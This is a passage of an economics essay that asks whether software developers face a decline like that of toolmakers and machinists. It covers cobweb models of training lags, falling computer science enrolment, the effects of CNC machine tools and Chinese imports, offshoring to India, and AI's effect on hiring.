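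Economists disagree about how much students look ahead. In a 2013 edition of the textbook, Borjas still judged that the evidence strongly supported cobwebs in many professions. Participants in the National Academies' discussion of Ryoo and Rosen's model pointed out that turning points are much harder to forecast than trends and often become clear in the data only years later. Some students may also overestimate their ability and enrol even when they know typical pay will be low.

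This disagreement matters less for the first surplus than for later swings, because a student who chose computer science in 2021 could have studied every available forecast and still not expected ChatGPT.

### When old code competes with new coders

Demand for coders can also rise and then fall without any delay in training. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2019), in *Robots Are Us*, model an economy in which code is durable, so it keeps working long after its author has been paid. The amount of code in use is

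code now = δ × code in the previous period + new code,

where δ (delta) is the share of old code that remains useful.

Suppose an economy uses 1,000 units of code, half of which go out of date each period. If a coder writes one unit per period, replacing the outdated code takes 500 coders. Then δ, the share of code that stays usable from one period to the next, rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Code is now a better investment because it lasts longer, so businesses decide to use 2,000 units. They still have 800 usable units and need 1,200 coders to write the rest. In the next period, however, 1,600 of the 2,000 units are still usable, so there is work for only 400 coders.

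Coders' pay follows a similar path in the model. It rises at first because buyers pay for the future use of new code as well as its immediate use. As old code piles up, new code becomes less valuable, pay falls and some coders move into service jobs. Lower pay can also reduce saving and investment so much that the economy eventually produces less than before.

Whether coders lose out in the long run depends on demand, as in the headcount formula. In the example, at least 500 coders would still have work after the boom if businesses wanted 2,500 units or more.

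The model is a useful warning that a hiring boom can cause a later slump, but it is a poor guide to the next few years. Each period lasts 30 to 40 years, and some simulations assume that companies replace only about 1% of their code a year. Benzell and colleagues say the real rate is unclear. American tax rules allow a useful life of three years for licensed software, while some programs in older nuclear power plants have run for more than 50 years. The model also assumes that maintained old code is a perfect substitute for new code, which leaves little room for new kinds of software.

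AI could raise or lower δ. If AI agents can maintain and update old programs by themselves, code will last longer and need fewer people. But if AI makes software so cheap that people write it for one occasion and throw it away, developers will compete with less old code.

### The boom in computer science degrees

After the 2007–09 recession, families worried about debt looked for degrees that led to good jobs, and computer science became the most sought-after degree subject in America, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026). Enrolment in four-year computer science programmes rose from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024. At the University of Michigan, the number of computer science majors more than tripled, from 748 in 2013 to 2,503 in 2023.

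Students were slow to notice that the job market had weakened. Software job postings peaked in early 2022. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022* (Gioino, 2026) describes a Census Bureau paper reporting that hiring of people aged 22 to 24 fell sharply in AI-exposed industries soon after ChatGPT's release. But enrolment in computer science kept rising until 2024.

One likely reason is that developers' median pay was still rising, so a student who chose by pay, as the cobweb model assumes, had no reason to choose anything else. Hiring had weakened, but students would have heard about that later, from older friends who couldn't find work. If so, sticky pay adds to a surplus both by reducing hiring and by continuing to attract students.

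Colleges added another delay. Dartmouth College began planning a $200 million building project for computer science in 2018 and opened it in 2022, a year after the number of students choosing the subject had peaked. Williams College had to turn large numbers of students away from introductory courses during the boom. Faculty at several colleges told MarketWatch that their departments had rushed to hire staff around 2023 and now had too many. A shortage of places limits the supply of graduates during a boom, and spare capacity gives departments a strong reason to recruit students during a slump.

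Ryoo and Rosen concluded from their research on engineers that it was a mistake for governments to subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless officials could predict the market better than the people in it. The advice to "learn to code" that many Americans heard in the 2010s was good for those who graduated by 2021, but it was still attracting students when hiring began to fall.

### The fall in enrolment

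Student numbers in the subject are now falling quickly. MarketWatch reports an 11% fall in autumn 2025, to 206,442 students, while Gioino reports a 3.6% fall, perhaps because the two figures cover different groups of students. In spring 2026, enrolment in computer and information sciences was 8.4% lower than a year earlier at four-year colleges and 11.2% lower at two-year colleges, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026).

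The decline has continued. The research centre's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that enrolment fell 12.4% from the previous autumn at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes. Total enrolment at all institutions barely changed, so students are choosing other subjects rather than giving up on college. Health subjects grew by 6.2% at four-year colleges.

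If the 12.4% fall applies to MarketWatch's count, about 181,000 students are now in four-year computer science programmes. That is 22% below the peak but 21% above the 2018 level.

Students are responding strongly even though average pay has not fallen. This fits Ryoo and Rosen's finding that students consider career prospects as well as current salaries. But the three-year delay suggests they react to bad news more than they predict it. They may now overreact, as in the cobweb model, especially if they believe AI will soon do all the coding.

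A computer science professor at Carleton College recalled to MarketWatch that enrolment also rose and collapsed around the dot-com bubble, in the early 2000s, and later recovered. That peak and the recent one are about two decades apart. In the simple cobweb model with a four-year degree, peaks are eight years apart, so training delays alone can't explain the pattern. More likely, large changes in demand, such as the rise and fall of internet companies and the growth of smartphones, caused the swings, and the training delay made each bust worse.

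### When fewer graduates will reach employers

Students who began a four-year degree in autumn 2024, when enrolment peaked, will graduate in 2028. The number of people looking for their first developer job could therefore stay high for another year or two.

The change will reach some colleges sooner because their students choose a major only after a year or two, which makes the delay closer to two years than four. Stanford awarded 70 fewer computer science degrees in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of almost 14% (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford*). At Carleton, 73 seniors are majoring in computer science, but only 34 juniors are.

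The supply of graduates may also fall more sharply than total enrolment. Suppose a college has four classes of 100 computer science students, and total enrolment drops by 11%, from 400 to 356. If no existing students leave, the new class must have 44 fewer students, a 44% drop. Some existing students are also switching subjects, so the number of new entrants has probably fallen by less than that. One 2026 graduate of Neumont University in Utah told MarketWatch that about half of her entering class had dropped out within three terms.

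Other routes into the field, such as bootcamps that teach programming in a few months, can expand during a boom and contract during a slump well before universities do.

Immigration can also adjust within about a year. Many foreign graduates need an H-1B visa, a temporary work permit that an employer must sponsor. The National Academy of Engineering argues that since the United States expanded these visas in 1990, employers have been able to bring in engineers without waiting for students to graduate. It argues that this makes the cycles shorter and the changes in pay smaller.

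That works less well if the government restricts visas for other reasons. The Trump administration wants to raise the fee for an H-1B visa to over $100,000, according to *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026). Many of the companies still hiring are small and have little experience sponsoring visas. Keeping foreign graduates out reduces today's surplus, but it does serious harm to those graduates and removes the quickest remedy if employers later run short of developers.

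### What happens to the surplus graduates

The number of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates in the United States tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024. Hollingsworth and Forster put these graduates' unemployment rate at around 7.1%, higher than for graduates in philosophy or art history. Gioino gives a rate of 5.6% for all recent college graduates in the second quarter of 2026. The gap is modest, but graduates who have taken other work do not count as unemployed.

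A second Census Bureau paper described by Gioino tracks graduates from the 10% of college subjects most exposed to AI. After ChatGPT's release, their chance of having a job three months after graduating fell by five percentage points, and their initial earnings fell by 13%. About half of the drop in earnings came from lower pay within the same industries. The rest came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying industries, mainly restaurants and shops.

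The earnings gap narrows over time but is still substantial years later for graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. This is better evidence of a surplus than average developer pay, which leaves out graduates who aren't working as developers. But the paper covers more than computing, and AI may not have caused all of the fall in earnings.

Many graduates who don't get developer jobs can still use their training. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Kuehn and Salzman, 2018) found that no more than about half of Americans with an engineering degree worked as engineers between 1993 and 2013. The share varies with the economy. In ASEE Prism's *Boom or bubble*, Salzman says that 60% to 70% of engineering graduates typically get an engineering job, but only 52% did in 2009, after the financial crisis.

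The related jobs open to computer science graduates are increasingly at companies outside the technology industry that want help with AI. Hollingsworth and Forster describe a Tulane University graduate who got few replies to hundreds of applications before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote AI inside the company. Georgia Tech also had an enquiry from a forestry company. These jobs may absorb a lot of people, though nobody seems to have counted how many such jobs there are.

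When developers move to related occupations, they reduce the surplus in their own occupation but spread some of it to the others. In Arrow's model, when demand rises in one of several related occupations, pay also rises in the others, because workers move towards the better-paid jobs. The reverse should happen when demand falls. If many developers apply to become systems analysts or IT managers, there will be downward pressure on pay in those occupations too.

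People can also enter the field from other subjects. Kuehn and Salzman report that between a fifth and a quarter of working engineers had degrees in other subjects, and nearly 12% had no degree at all. Falling enrolment in computer science therefore doesn't reduce the supply of developers one for one. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that computer science departments are teaching AI to students of psychology, music and other subjects. At Northwestern University, the number of new computer science majors is shrinking, yet the department wants to hire three more professors. Few of these students will become full-time developers, but some will be able to do work that their employers would otherwise have given to a developer.

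### How far enrolment has to fall

Developers who retire or change careers also make room for graduates. Even in a growing field, replacements can account for most openings. According to ASEE Prism, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 1.1 million new jobs for scientists and engineers in the decade to 2020, and another 1.3 million openings from people leaving.

Even so, slower job growth affects the number of newcomers employers need much more than it affects total employment. If 30 of 1,000 developers leave the occupation each year and employment grows by 5% a year, employers need 80 newcomers, 50 for new jobs and 30 as replacements. If growth slows to 1%, they need only 40, half as many, even though total employment is still rising. Crane and Soto found roughly this slowdown among coders after ChatGPT's release.

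Suppose colleges planned for 80 new developers a year, but employers needed only 40. If colleges took four years to adjust, they would produce a surplus of 160 people. Cutting the number of new developers to 40 would then only stop the surplus from growing. To clear it within another four years, the number would have to drop to zero, unless some of the 160 found other careers or demand picked up.

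The real numbers are uncertain, because many computer science graduates never become developers and many developers studied something else. But the example suggests that a 22% fall in enrolment may not be enough by itself to clear a surplus quickly. Much of the early reduction would probably have to come from people moving into other jobs, with growing demand or smaller graduating classes helping later. A surplus is unlikely to last for decades unless AI keeps reducing demand faster than students can respond.

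### Whether employers could run short of senior developers

The fall in junior hiring creates a second delay, because a graduate needs years of work to become a senior developer. Tracy Camp, who leads the Computing Research Association, told Hollingsworth and Forster that if companies don't change how they hire, they will have no mid-level staff in a few years. The association has been urging companies to invest in entry-level workers.

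Suppose an industry has 1,000 senior developers. Each year 50 leave and 50 juniors gain enough experience to replace them. If companies cut junior hiring by 40% for five years, only 30 juniors a year will be ready for promotion once those smaller groups gain enough experience. After five years of that, the industry will have 900 seniors, 10% fewer than before. The shortage begins long after the hiring cuts, and new graduates can't fill it immediately.

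Individual companies have little reason to prevent this, since a competitor can hire away a junior they have trained. Some employers would rather leave the training to colleges. A computer science professor at Tulane told Hollingsworth and Forster that companies now want graduates who can go straight into something like a middle management role. If colleges tried to provide that training, degrees might take longer, which would lengthen the delay in supply.

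The chief executive of Neumont University expects that falling enrolment and a recovery in demand could eventually leave employers short of qualified graduates. Neumont is a for-profit college and has an interest in saying so, but the cobweb model predicts the same thing. In the earlier example, pay rises to $106,000 four years after the drop.

That rebound depends on demand staying where it is. If employers cut their demand by another 16,000 graduates by the time the smaller class finishes, pay stays at $90,000 and there is no shortage. Likewise, the 900 senior developers in the example above would be enough if AI had reduced the need for them by 10% in the meantime.

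Companies could also train people faster. AI tools can explain unfamiliar code to junior developers at any hour, though those who let the tools do all the work may learn less. Some of the graduates now in other jobs could come back, but they would be out of practice, and many never do. Gioino cites research finding that 52% of American graduates were in jobs that don't require a degree within a year of leaving college, and 45% were a decade later.

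A temporary shortage of experienced developers in the early 2030s is therefore plausible, even if too many graduates are looking for work today. The sooner AI can do senior developers' work, the less likely that shortage becomes. Companies that have stopped hiring juniors are in effect betting that AI will be able to do this work before they run short of senior developers.

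## What happened to toolmakers and machinists

Under the pessimistic argument, developers' pay would follow pay in the skilled metal trades, and the closest examples are machinists and toolmakers. Machinists cut precise metal parts, such as titanium bone screws and car pistons, on lathes, milling machines and other machine tools. Tool and die makers, or toolmakers, make the equipment that factories use to mass-produce parts. A die, for example, is a metal form that can press sheet metal into the shape of a car door. Some of this work must be accurate to a ten-thousandth of an inch, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers* (2026).

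Toolmakers are a fair comparison with developers because they also spend years learning a specialised skill. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tool and Die Makers*, a handbook entry from the late 2000s, says that most need four or five years of classes and paid work to qualify, about as long as a computer science degree. Many toolmakers also design tools. Machinists' training varies more, from learning on the job to apprenticeships lasting several years.

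### Far fewer toolmakers, at lower real pay

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* reports 105,210 toolmakers in the United States, and its *Occupational Employment and Wages, November 2004* reports 99,420. O\*NET's *National Employment Trends* reports 55,200 for 2024 and projects 49,300 for 2034. The 2024 figure is 44% lower than the 2004 figure. The newest official figures are slightly higher, at 56,700 for 2025 and a projected 51,500 for 2035.

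The 2002 and 2004 counts come from the survey of employers and the later ones from the government's employment projections, so the match isn't exact. Two other series also show a steep fall. FRED has the household survey's count of full-time toolmakers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Manufacturing* counts everyone who works in specialist tool and die shops, including office staff. Here are the changes between 2006 and 2025:

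| Series | 2006 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmakers, official handbook | 101,000 | 56,700 | −44% |
| Full-time toolmakers, household survey | 93,000 | 27,000 | −71% |
| All workers in tool and die shops | 78,300 | 49,000 | −37% |

The household figure is the least reliable because it rests on few people and jumps around from year to year.

Machinist employment held steady for much longer. Employers reported 361,280 machinists in May 2004 and 360,340 in May 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The number then fell to 288,300 in 2025, though the Bureau expects it to rise by 1% over the next ten years. Some of the recent fall may be due to classification, because the Bureau puts machinists who mainly program or run computer-controlled machines in other occupations. A machinist whose employer buys new equipment can therefore stop being counted as a machinist while staying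 in the same job.

To compare pay over time, start with the toolmakers' median of $20.84 an hour in November 2004:

1. Over a full-time year of 2,080 hours, that is about $43,350.
2. The US consumer price index rose from 191.0 in November 2004 to 314.1 in May 2024.
3. Keeping up with prices would therefore have required $43,350 × 314.1/191.0, or about $71,300.
4. The median in May 2024 was $63,180, which is 11% less.

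Machinists' real pay rose by 2% between May 2004 and May 2025, while toolmakers' real pay fell by 12%. Machinists earned a median of $33,960 in May 2004, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004*. That is about $57,700 in May 2025 prices, and their median in May 2025 was $58,750.

Toolmakers' pay advantage over machinists has therefore shrunk, from 26% in 2004 to 9% in 2025. Pay also fell within industries, so a shift towards lower-paying industries doesn't seem to explain this. Toolmakers at plastics manufacturers earned a median of $20.79 an hour in 2006 and $61,670 a year in 2025, a fall of about 10% after inflation.

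Toolmaking lost over 40% of its jobs while real pay fell by about 12%. If falling demand were the only cause, the pay model used earlier would imply a labour supply elasticity of about 4.4. That is much higher than the 0.5 and 2 used in the developer examples, but plausible over two decades, because older workers have time to retire and young people can choose other work. The true figure is probably lower, since some young people would have turned away from factory work whatever it paid.

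### What computer-controlled machine tools did

A skilled machinist used to guide a machine tool by hand, turning wheels and levers to follow a drawing. Computer numerical control, or CNC, replaces those movements with a program, so someone with less skill can run the machine.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the first numerically controlled tool in the early 1950s, under contract to the US Air Force, but it was too expensive for most factories. Japanese companies developed cheaper versions in the late 1960s, and microprocessors cut the cost again in the 1970s. The computer-controlled share of Japan's lathe exports rose from a quarter in 1975 to 95% in 1985.

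Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, estimated what this did to American workers. As with Copilot, comparing buyers with non-buyers would be misleading, because growing or well-run factories may buy more of the machines. Boustan and colleagues relied instead on the fact that some types of tool were easier to computerise than others. Lathes changed early, for example, and grinding machines late. An industry's exposure to CNC in a given year is

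exposure = s₁ × c₁ + s₂ × c₂ + …

Here s₁ is the share of the industry's tools that were of type 1 in 1958, before the technology spread, and c₁ is the computer-controlled share of all type 1 tools exported by Japan, Germany and Italy since 1971. Boustan and colleagues left out American-made tools because demand from American factories could have influenced their design.

Suppose 60% of lathes and 20% of grinding machines exported so far are computer-controlled. An industry whose tools were 70% lathes and 30% grinding machines in 1958 has an exposure of 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. An industry with the reverse proportions has an exposure of 32%. The 16-point gap comes from equipment that the two industries bought before anyone could have planned for CNC.

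Boustan and colleagues compared seven metal industries between 1968 and 2007. These are the estimated effects of 10 more points of exposure, roughly the gap between aircraft and car manufacturing in 1990:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Value added per worker | +9% |
| Production workers | −11% |
| All workers | −6% (not statistically significant) |
| Men without a high school diploma | −21% |
| Men with only a high school diploma | −14% |
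| Men with a college degree | +18% |

(Value added is sales minus the cost of materials and other purchases.)

Output per worker rose by more than the number of workers fell, so total value added grew by about 3%. The number of parts made may have grown more if their price dropped. Cheaper machining still didn't create enough extra work to preserve jobs on the factory floor. Workers' share of value added also fell, by 1.6 percentage points.

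The fall in production jobs is the study's most reliable result, since it appears in every version of the analysis. The effect on total employment is much less certain. The study covers only seven industries, so one can change the result. Excluding the makers of precision mechanisms turns the 6% fall into a statistically significant 19% fall and removes the gain for college graduates. *Automation After the Assembly Line* (2022), an earlier version of the study, reported that the same increase in exposure *raised* total employment by 25%. The researchers have since dropped that result, but people who cite this history to show that automation creates jobs may still be relying on it.

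Metalworkers in exposed industries were more likely to go back to school, with enrolment up by 2.5 percentage points from an average of about 5%. Non-union jobs fell by 15%. Union jobs showed no change, but the margin of error is wide enough to include an equally large loss. Unions did sometimes bargain for protection. At a General Motors plant in New Jersey that adopted the machines in 1984, the union negotiated buyouts and job guarantees.

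Boustan and colleagues also compared 722 local job markets between 1970 and 2000. Where exposure rose by 3 points more, the share of the population working in metal manufacturing fell by about 3.2 points more. But total manufacturing employment hardly changed, because other kinds of factories employed more people, and overall employment didn't fall significantly. Totals for a whole area can't show whether the displaced metalworkers took those other jobs or different people did.

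The machines also created a new occupation. The United States had 28,300 CNC tool programmers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Metal and Plastic Machine Workers*. Crane and Soto count them among their coders. The Bureau projects that by 2034 the country will lose about five machine-operating jobs for every programming job it adds. The number of programmers would rise 13%, to 31,900, and the number of operators would fall 11%, from 177,100 to 158,100.

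Programming the machines pays only slightly more than toolmaking, but much more than operating them. In May 2024, the median pay was $65,670 for programming and $49,970 for operating. Toolmakers often learn to write these programs as part of their training, so many of them could do the new work, but there wasn't much of it.

### What imports from China did

Toolmakers can lose their jobs to foreign competition even if no one imports tools. If a furniture or car-parts factory closes because its customers buy from China, it no longer needs new dies or repairs to its old ones.

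The best-known research on this competition, by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compares local areas whose industries faced many Chinese imports with areas whose industries faced few. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) finds that the import surge levelled off in 2010, but that the most exposed areas still had fewer manufacturing jobs, lower overall employment and lower income per person in 2019.

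"On the Persistence of the China Shock" estimates that import competition reduced the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, which is 55% of the total decline. According to the paper's abstract, 86% of the loss from import competition showed up as lower overall employment. For every 10,000 people, there were about 154 fewer manufacturing jobs and 132 fewer people in work. Other employers made up for very little of the loss, in contrast to what Boustan and colleagues found for CNC.

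Economists had expected people to move to places with better job prospects, but Bertrand (2021), responding to the paper in *Comments and Discussion*, points out that this largely didn't happen. Cheaper goods were some compensation, and Brookings' summary of the research describes the overall benefit to the American economy as positive but small. But Autor and colleagues find that average real income fell in a substantial fraction of areas, even on generous estimates of the savings to shoppers.

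*Places versus People*, a later paper by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, uses records of individual workers and finds that the number of jobs in exposed areas more than recovered after 2010. But the share of people with a job stayed low, and manufacturing kept shrinking. The recovery came mainly from people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived and who took jobs outside manufacturing. The number of jobs in a town could therefore recover while many of its former factory workers were no better off.

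### Which cause mattered more for toolmakers

Neither study estimates how many toolmakers lost their jobs to machines and how many to imports. The Bureau of Labor Statistics blamed both in its handbook entry from the 2000s. When Boustan and colleagues accounted for Chinese imports, their estimate of CNC's effect barely changed, because CNC affected metal industries most, while imports were concentrated in goods such as textiles and plastics.

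The timing suggests that losing customers hurt tool and die shops more than computer-controlled (CNC) tools did. Employment in the shops grew by 19% between 1987 and 1998, when CNC was already spreading fast. It then fell by almost half by 2010, the year Chinese import competition levelled off. Part of that fall came before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and part came from recessions, including a 16% loss of jobs in 2009 alone. Imports therefore can't explain the whole fall, but CNC explains it poorly, because the fall was sudden and CNC had been spreading since the 1970s.

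More recent figures also suggest a shortage of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Output per Worker for Manufacturing* puts output per worker in these shops 4.6% higher in 2022 than in 2017. If the amount of work had stayed the same, that gain would have cut jobs by about 4%. Jobs fell by 15%, so total output must have fallen by about 11%. The productivity series is erratic, and it dropped by 10% the following year. But combined with the job figures, it implies that output was at least 11% below its 2017 level in every year from 2019 to 2023.

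Falling US demand for toolmakers' products accounts for a large part of what happened to the trade. If customers had kept ordering as much as before, higher productivity would have removed far fewer jobs. This matters for the parallel with software because the argument about AI starts from a productivity gain, which doesn't by itself reduce demand for a product.

### What displaced workers lost

Toolmakers' median pay, like developers', leaves out people who have moved to other work, and those who lose a job in a shrinking industry often do much worse. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling companies, many in the early 1980s. Years later, they were still earning about 25% less than they otherwise would have. The losses were large even among those who found work at similar companies, probably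 because much of what they knew was useful only to their old employer.

Losses also depend on the unemployment rate when people lose their jobs. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) studied American men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. Over the following 20 years, they lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Many tool and die workers lost their jobs at an especially bad time, during the recession of 2008–09, when American unemployment was rising towards 10%.

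These averages cover many occupations, so a toolmaker's loss could be larger or smaller. But they show why a 12% fall in median pay understates the harm to the trade.

### A shrinking trade with unfilled jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected a rapid decline in toolmaking, from 101,000 jobs in 2006 to 91,000 in 2016. In the same handbook entry, it also predicted "excellent job opportunities". Employers in parts of the country were already struggling to find qualified people.

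A trade can lose jobs and still be short of workers because it has to replace people who leave. Suppose that in a trade of 1,000 workers, 40 retire or change careers each year and 10 jobs disappear, so employers need 30 newcomers. If 20 people finish their training, employers are 10 workers short. If 50 finish, there are 20 too many. The same decline in jobs can lead to a shortage or a surplus, depending on how many people train.

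The Bureau expected too few people to train as toolmakers. Young people with the right abilities usually preferred to go to college or didn't want factory work. An employer also has to pay an apprentice for several years, and a company unsure of its future orders has good reason not to. As the trade shrinks, both of these factors reduce the number of newcomers.

Projections to 2034 show toolmaking losing about 590 jobs a year but still having 4,700 openings a year. These figures imply that about 5,300 people, nearly a tenth of the occupation, will leave it each year. Many will move to other jobs rather than retire.

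A shrinking trade therefore need not have a surplus of workers. A surplus appears only if newcomers outnumber the places that leavers free up, or if jobs disappear faster than workers leave voluntarily. Newcomers can become too numerous when students keep choosing a career after demand for it has dropped, as in the cobweb model. In toolmaking, the Bureau saw a risk of too few newcomers, because young people had already lost interest.

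The forecast of excellent opportunities was still too optimistic, because jobs disappeared much faster than the Bureau expected. Employers reported 73,510 toolmakers in May 2017, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 27% fewer than in 2006. The Bureau had predicted a 10% fall between 2006 and 2016. If the trade in the example above lost 29 jobs a year instead of 10, which is roughly what happened, it would have openings for only 11 of the 20 people who finish training. An apprentice who started in 2008 because of the forecast would have seen tool and die shops lose 18% of their jobs within two years, though many of those jobs had returned by 2012.

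Pay is another reason to doubt that the shortage was severe. Employers who badly needed toolmakers should have bid up wages, but real pay was 5% lower in 2017 than in 2004 and has fallen further since. Foreign competition probably explains how pay could fall while employers struggled to hire. A shop that raised its prices to cover higher wages would have lost orders to cheaper suppliers abroad, so it left the job unfilled and complained of a shortage.

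## How far software resembles those trades

Losing customers seems to have hurt toolmakers more than new machines did, and many of those customers had lost business to foreign competitors. Software is even easier to buy from abroad than a die, because nobody has to ship it. American companies were already sending programming work to India and elsewhere in the 2000s, so developers have faced this threat for about two decades.

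### What economists expected from offshoring

The economist Alan Blinder made the best-known estimate of how many American jobs could move. Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, scored occupations from 0 to 100 by asking up to three questions:

1. Does the worker have to be at a particular place in the United States, as a dentist does? If so, the job can't move.
2. If not, does the worker have to be near the rest of the team? If not, the job can move very easily.
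3. If so, does the whole team have to be in the United States? If not, the job can move, but only along with the team.

Computer programmers scored 100, the same as data entry workers. Software engineers, the term official statistics then used for software developers, scored 74 because Blinder thought they needed to be near their teams. Machinists scored 61. The scores only rank jobs, but they imply that programming was easier to move abroad than skilled metalwork.

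Blinder concluded that 22% to 29% of American jobs, or 29 to 38 million, could already be offshored or would become offshorable within a decade or two, but expected far fewer to actually move. The consultancy Forrester forecast that 3.4 million American service jobs, or about 2.4% of the workforce, would move offshore by 2015. Estimates of the share of jobs that could be offshored ranged from 11% to 38%, which Blinder later called "distressingly wide".

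The scores also depended heavily on personal judgement. Blinder hired a human resources specialist to score the same occupations independently. Among the 202 that both thought could move, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.38, where 1 means perfect agreement.

In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) checked what had happened to 414 of these occupations about a decade later. High-scoring jobs had grown no more slowly than low-scoring ones, but more people in the high-scoring jobs were working from home within the United States than before. Ozimek argues that manufacturers moved abroad mainly to cut costs, while buyers of skilled office work care more about quality.

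This is good evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it doesn't show that offshoring eliminated no American jobs, since an occupation can lose work to India and still grow. Ozimek also relies partly on data from Upwork, which runs a website for hiring remote freelancers and benefits from good news about remote work. And the occupation at the top of Blinder's list did shrink.

### Fewer programmers, more developers

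Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had fewer computer programmers than at any time since 1980, although total employment had grown by nearly 75%. Over the years when programmers were disappearing, software developers multiplied. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and the bureau's later surveys of employers give these figures:

| Occupation | 2000 | 2003 | 2025 | Change, 2000–2025 |
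|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 530,730 | 431,640 | 92,230 | −83% |
| Software engineers, later developers | 639,250 | 677,900 | 1,687,890 | +164% |
| Both | 1,169,980 | 1,109,540 | 1,780,120 | +52% |

Some of the change is only in how jobs are labeled. In 2004 the Bureau of Labor Statistics still defined programmers as people who turned a project's requirements into a detailed plan and then into code, and who might also program websites. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* described them as mainly writing code from specifications that developers or others had drawn up. Someone who did both the planning and the coding would have fitted the first definition well and the second badly. The Computer Boys' *How many programmers are there?*, a post on a computing history blog, makes the same point about an earlier revision in 2000. The labels are still loose,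 and O\*NET lists "Java Developer" as a typical job title for a programmer.

Relabelling programmers as developers can explain at most 42% of the growth in developer jobs shown in the table. The number of programmer jobs fell by about 438,500 while the number of developer jobs grew by about 1,048,600. Even if every lost programmer job had been relabelled as a developer job, the other 610,000 developer jobs would still be a real increase.

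Relabelling therefore probably explains only part of the decline in programmers, though it could explain all of it. In the household survey, which relies on how people describe their own work, the number of full-time programmers fell by 49% over the same period. If the employers' count had also fallen by 49%, it would now be about 271,000 instead of 92,000. The gap of 179,000, about two-fifths of the decline in the employers' count, looks like a difference in labels. The share due to relabelling is probably higher, because many workers have also stopped calling themselves programmers.

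The early 2000s are the clearest case of real losses. Between 2000 and 2003, the number of programming jobs fell by 99,000 while software engineering jobs rose by only 39,000, a combined loss of at least 60,000. But the dot-com bubble also burst in this period, and these figures don't show how much of the loss was due to that and how much to offshoring.

The combined total then grew by 60% from 2003 to 2025, about three times as fast as overall American employment. Toolmakers had no closely related occupation that was growing like this.

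Programmers' median hourly pay also rose more slowly, by 74% between 2000 and 2025, while developers' pay about doubled. Consumer prices rose by roughly 85%, so programmers' real pay fell slightly, as toolmakers' did. Relabelling may again explain part of the fall, because moving the more skilled programmers into another category lowers the median for those who remain.

Offshoring and automation may both have reduced demand for programmers who only turn other people's designs into code. If so, developers who mostly do that work could face a similar decline. The programmers' history is a poor guide to the field as a whole because the field kept growing.

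### India's software industry under AI

India built a large industry on the work that American programmers feared losing. Its revenue was $315 billion in the year to March 2026, including $246 billion from exports, according to the trade association Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026* reports that the industry employs about 5.95 million people, up from 5.67 million two years earlier. These totals include back-office services and hardware as well as software.

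American and Indian software employment therefore grew together for years, which is evidence against the idea that the amount of programming work is fixed. America might still have gained more jobs without offshoring. But the outcome was very different from what happened in toolmaking, where American shops lost work that they never got back.

India is also a useful place to look for the effects of AI, because routine coding for foreign clients ought to be among the easiest work to automate. Nasscom reports that the industry's workforce still grew by 2.3% in the latest year, but revenue grew by 6.1%, so revenue per worker rose by nearly 4%. Business Today (2026) reports that much of the hiring came from centres in India that foreign companies run for themselves. Foreign companies are therefore still moving work to India, but they increasingly employ the staff directly instead of paying an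 Indian contractor.

The big contractors are adding few employees. The five largest added 16,055 between April and September 2026 (Business Standard, *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak*, 2026). One of them, Infosys, had 332,542 employees at the end of September, only 551 more than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%*, 2026). The staffing company HAN Digital expected the whole industry to add fewer than 70,000 people in those six months, compared with about 95,000 in the same months of 2025 (*India's IT-BPM Hiring Slowdown*, 2026).

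Nasscom's president says that hiring from universities has fallen significantly, which resembles the drop in junior hiring in America. But the latest figures are mixed. HCLTech, another of the five, took on 6,136 new graduates between July and September 2026, up from 1,056 in the previous three months, according to IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026) reports that Tata Consultancy Services took on 10,000. One good quarter doesn't establish a recovery, and weak demand from clients could explain the slow growth just as well as AI.

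AI could shift the competition between American and Indian developers in either direction. It could make offshore engineers more attractive to hire, though the Copilot study was too imprecise to show whether it has. Or it could do routine work so cheaply that American clients would no longer save much by sending it to India.

American software developers have coped with foreign competition much better than toolmakers have, mainly because demand for software was growing. Software still looks more exposed to that competition than toolmaking, since code is so easy to send between countries.

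### Whether demand is still growing

Growing demand is software's biggest advantage over toolmaking. American software output has been growing by about 9.3% a year, while tool and die shops produce less than they used to.

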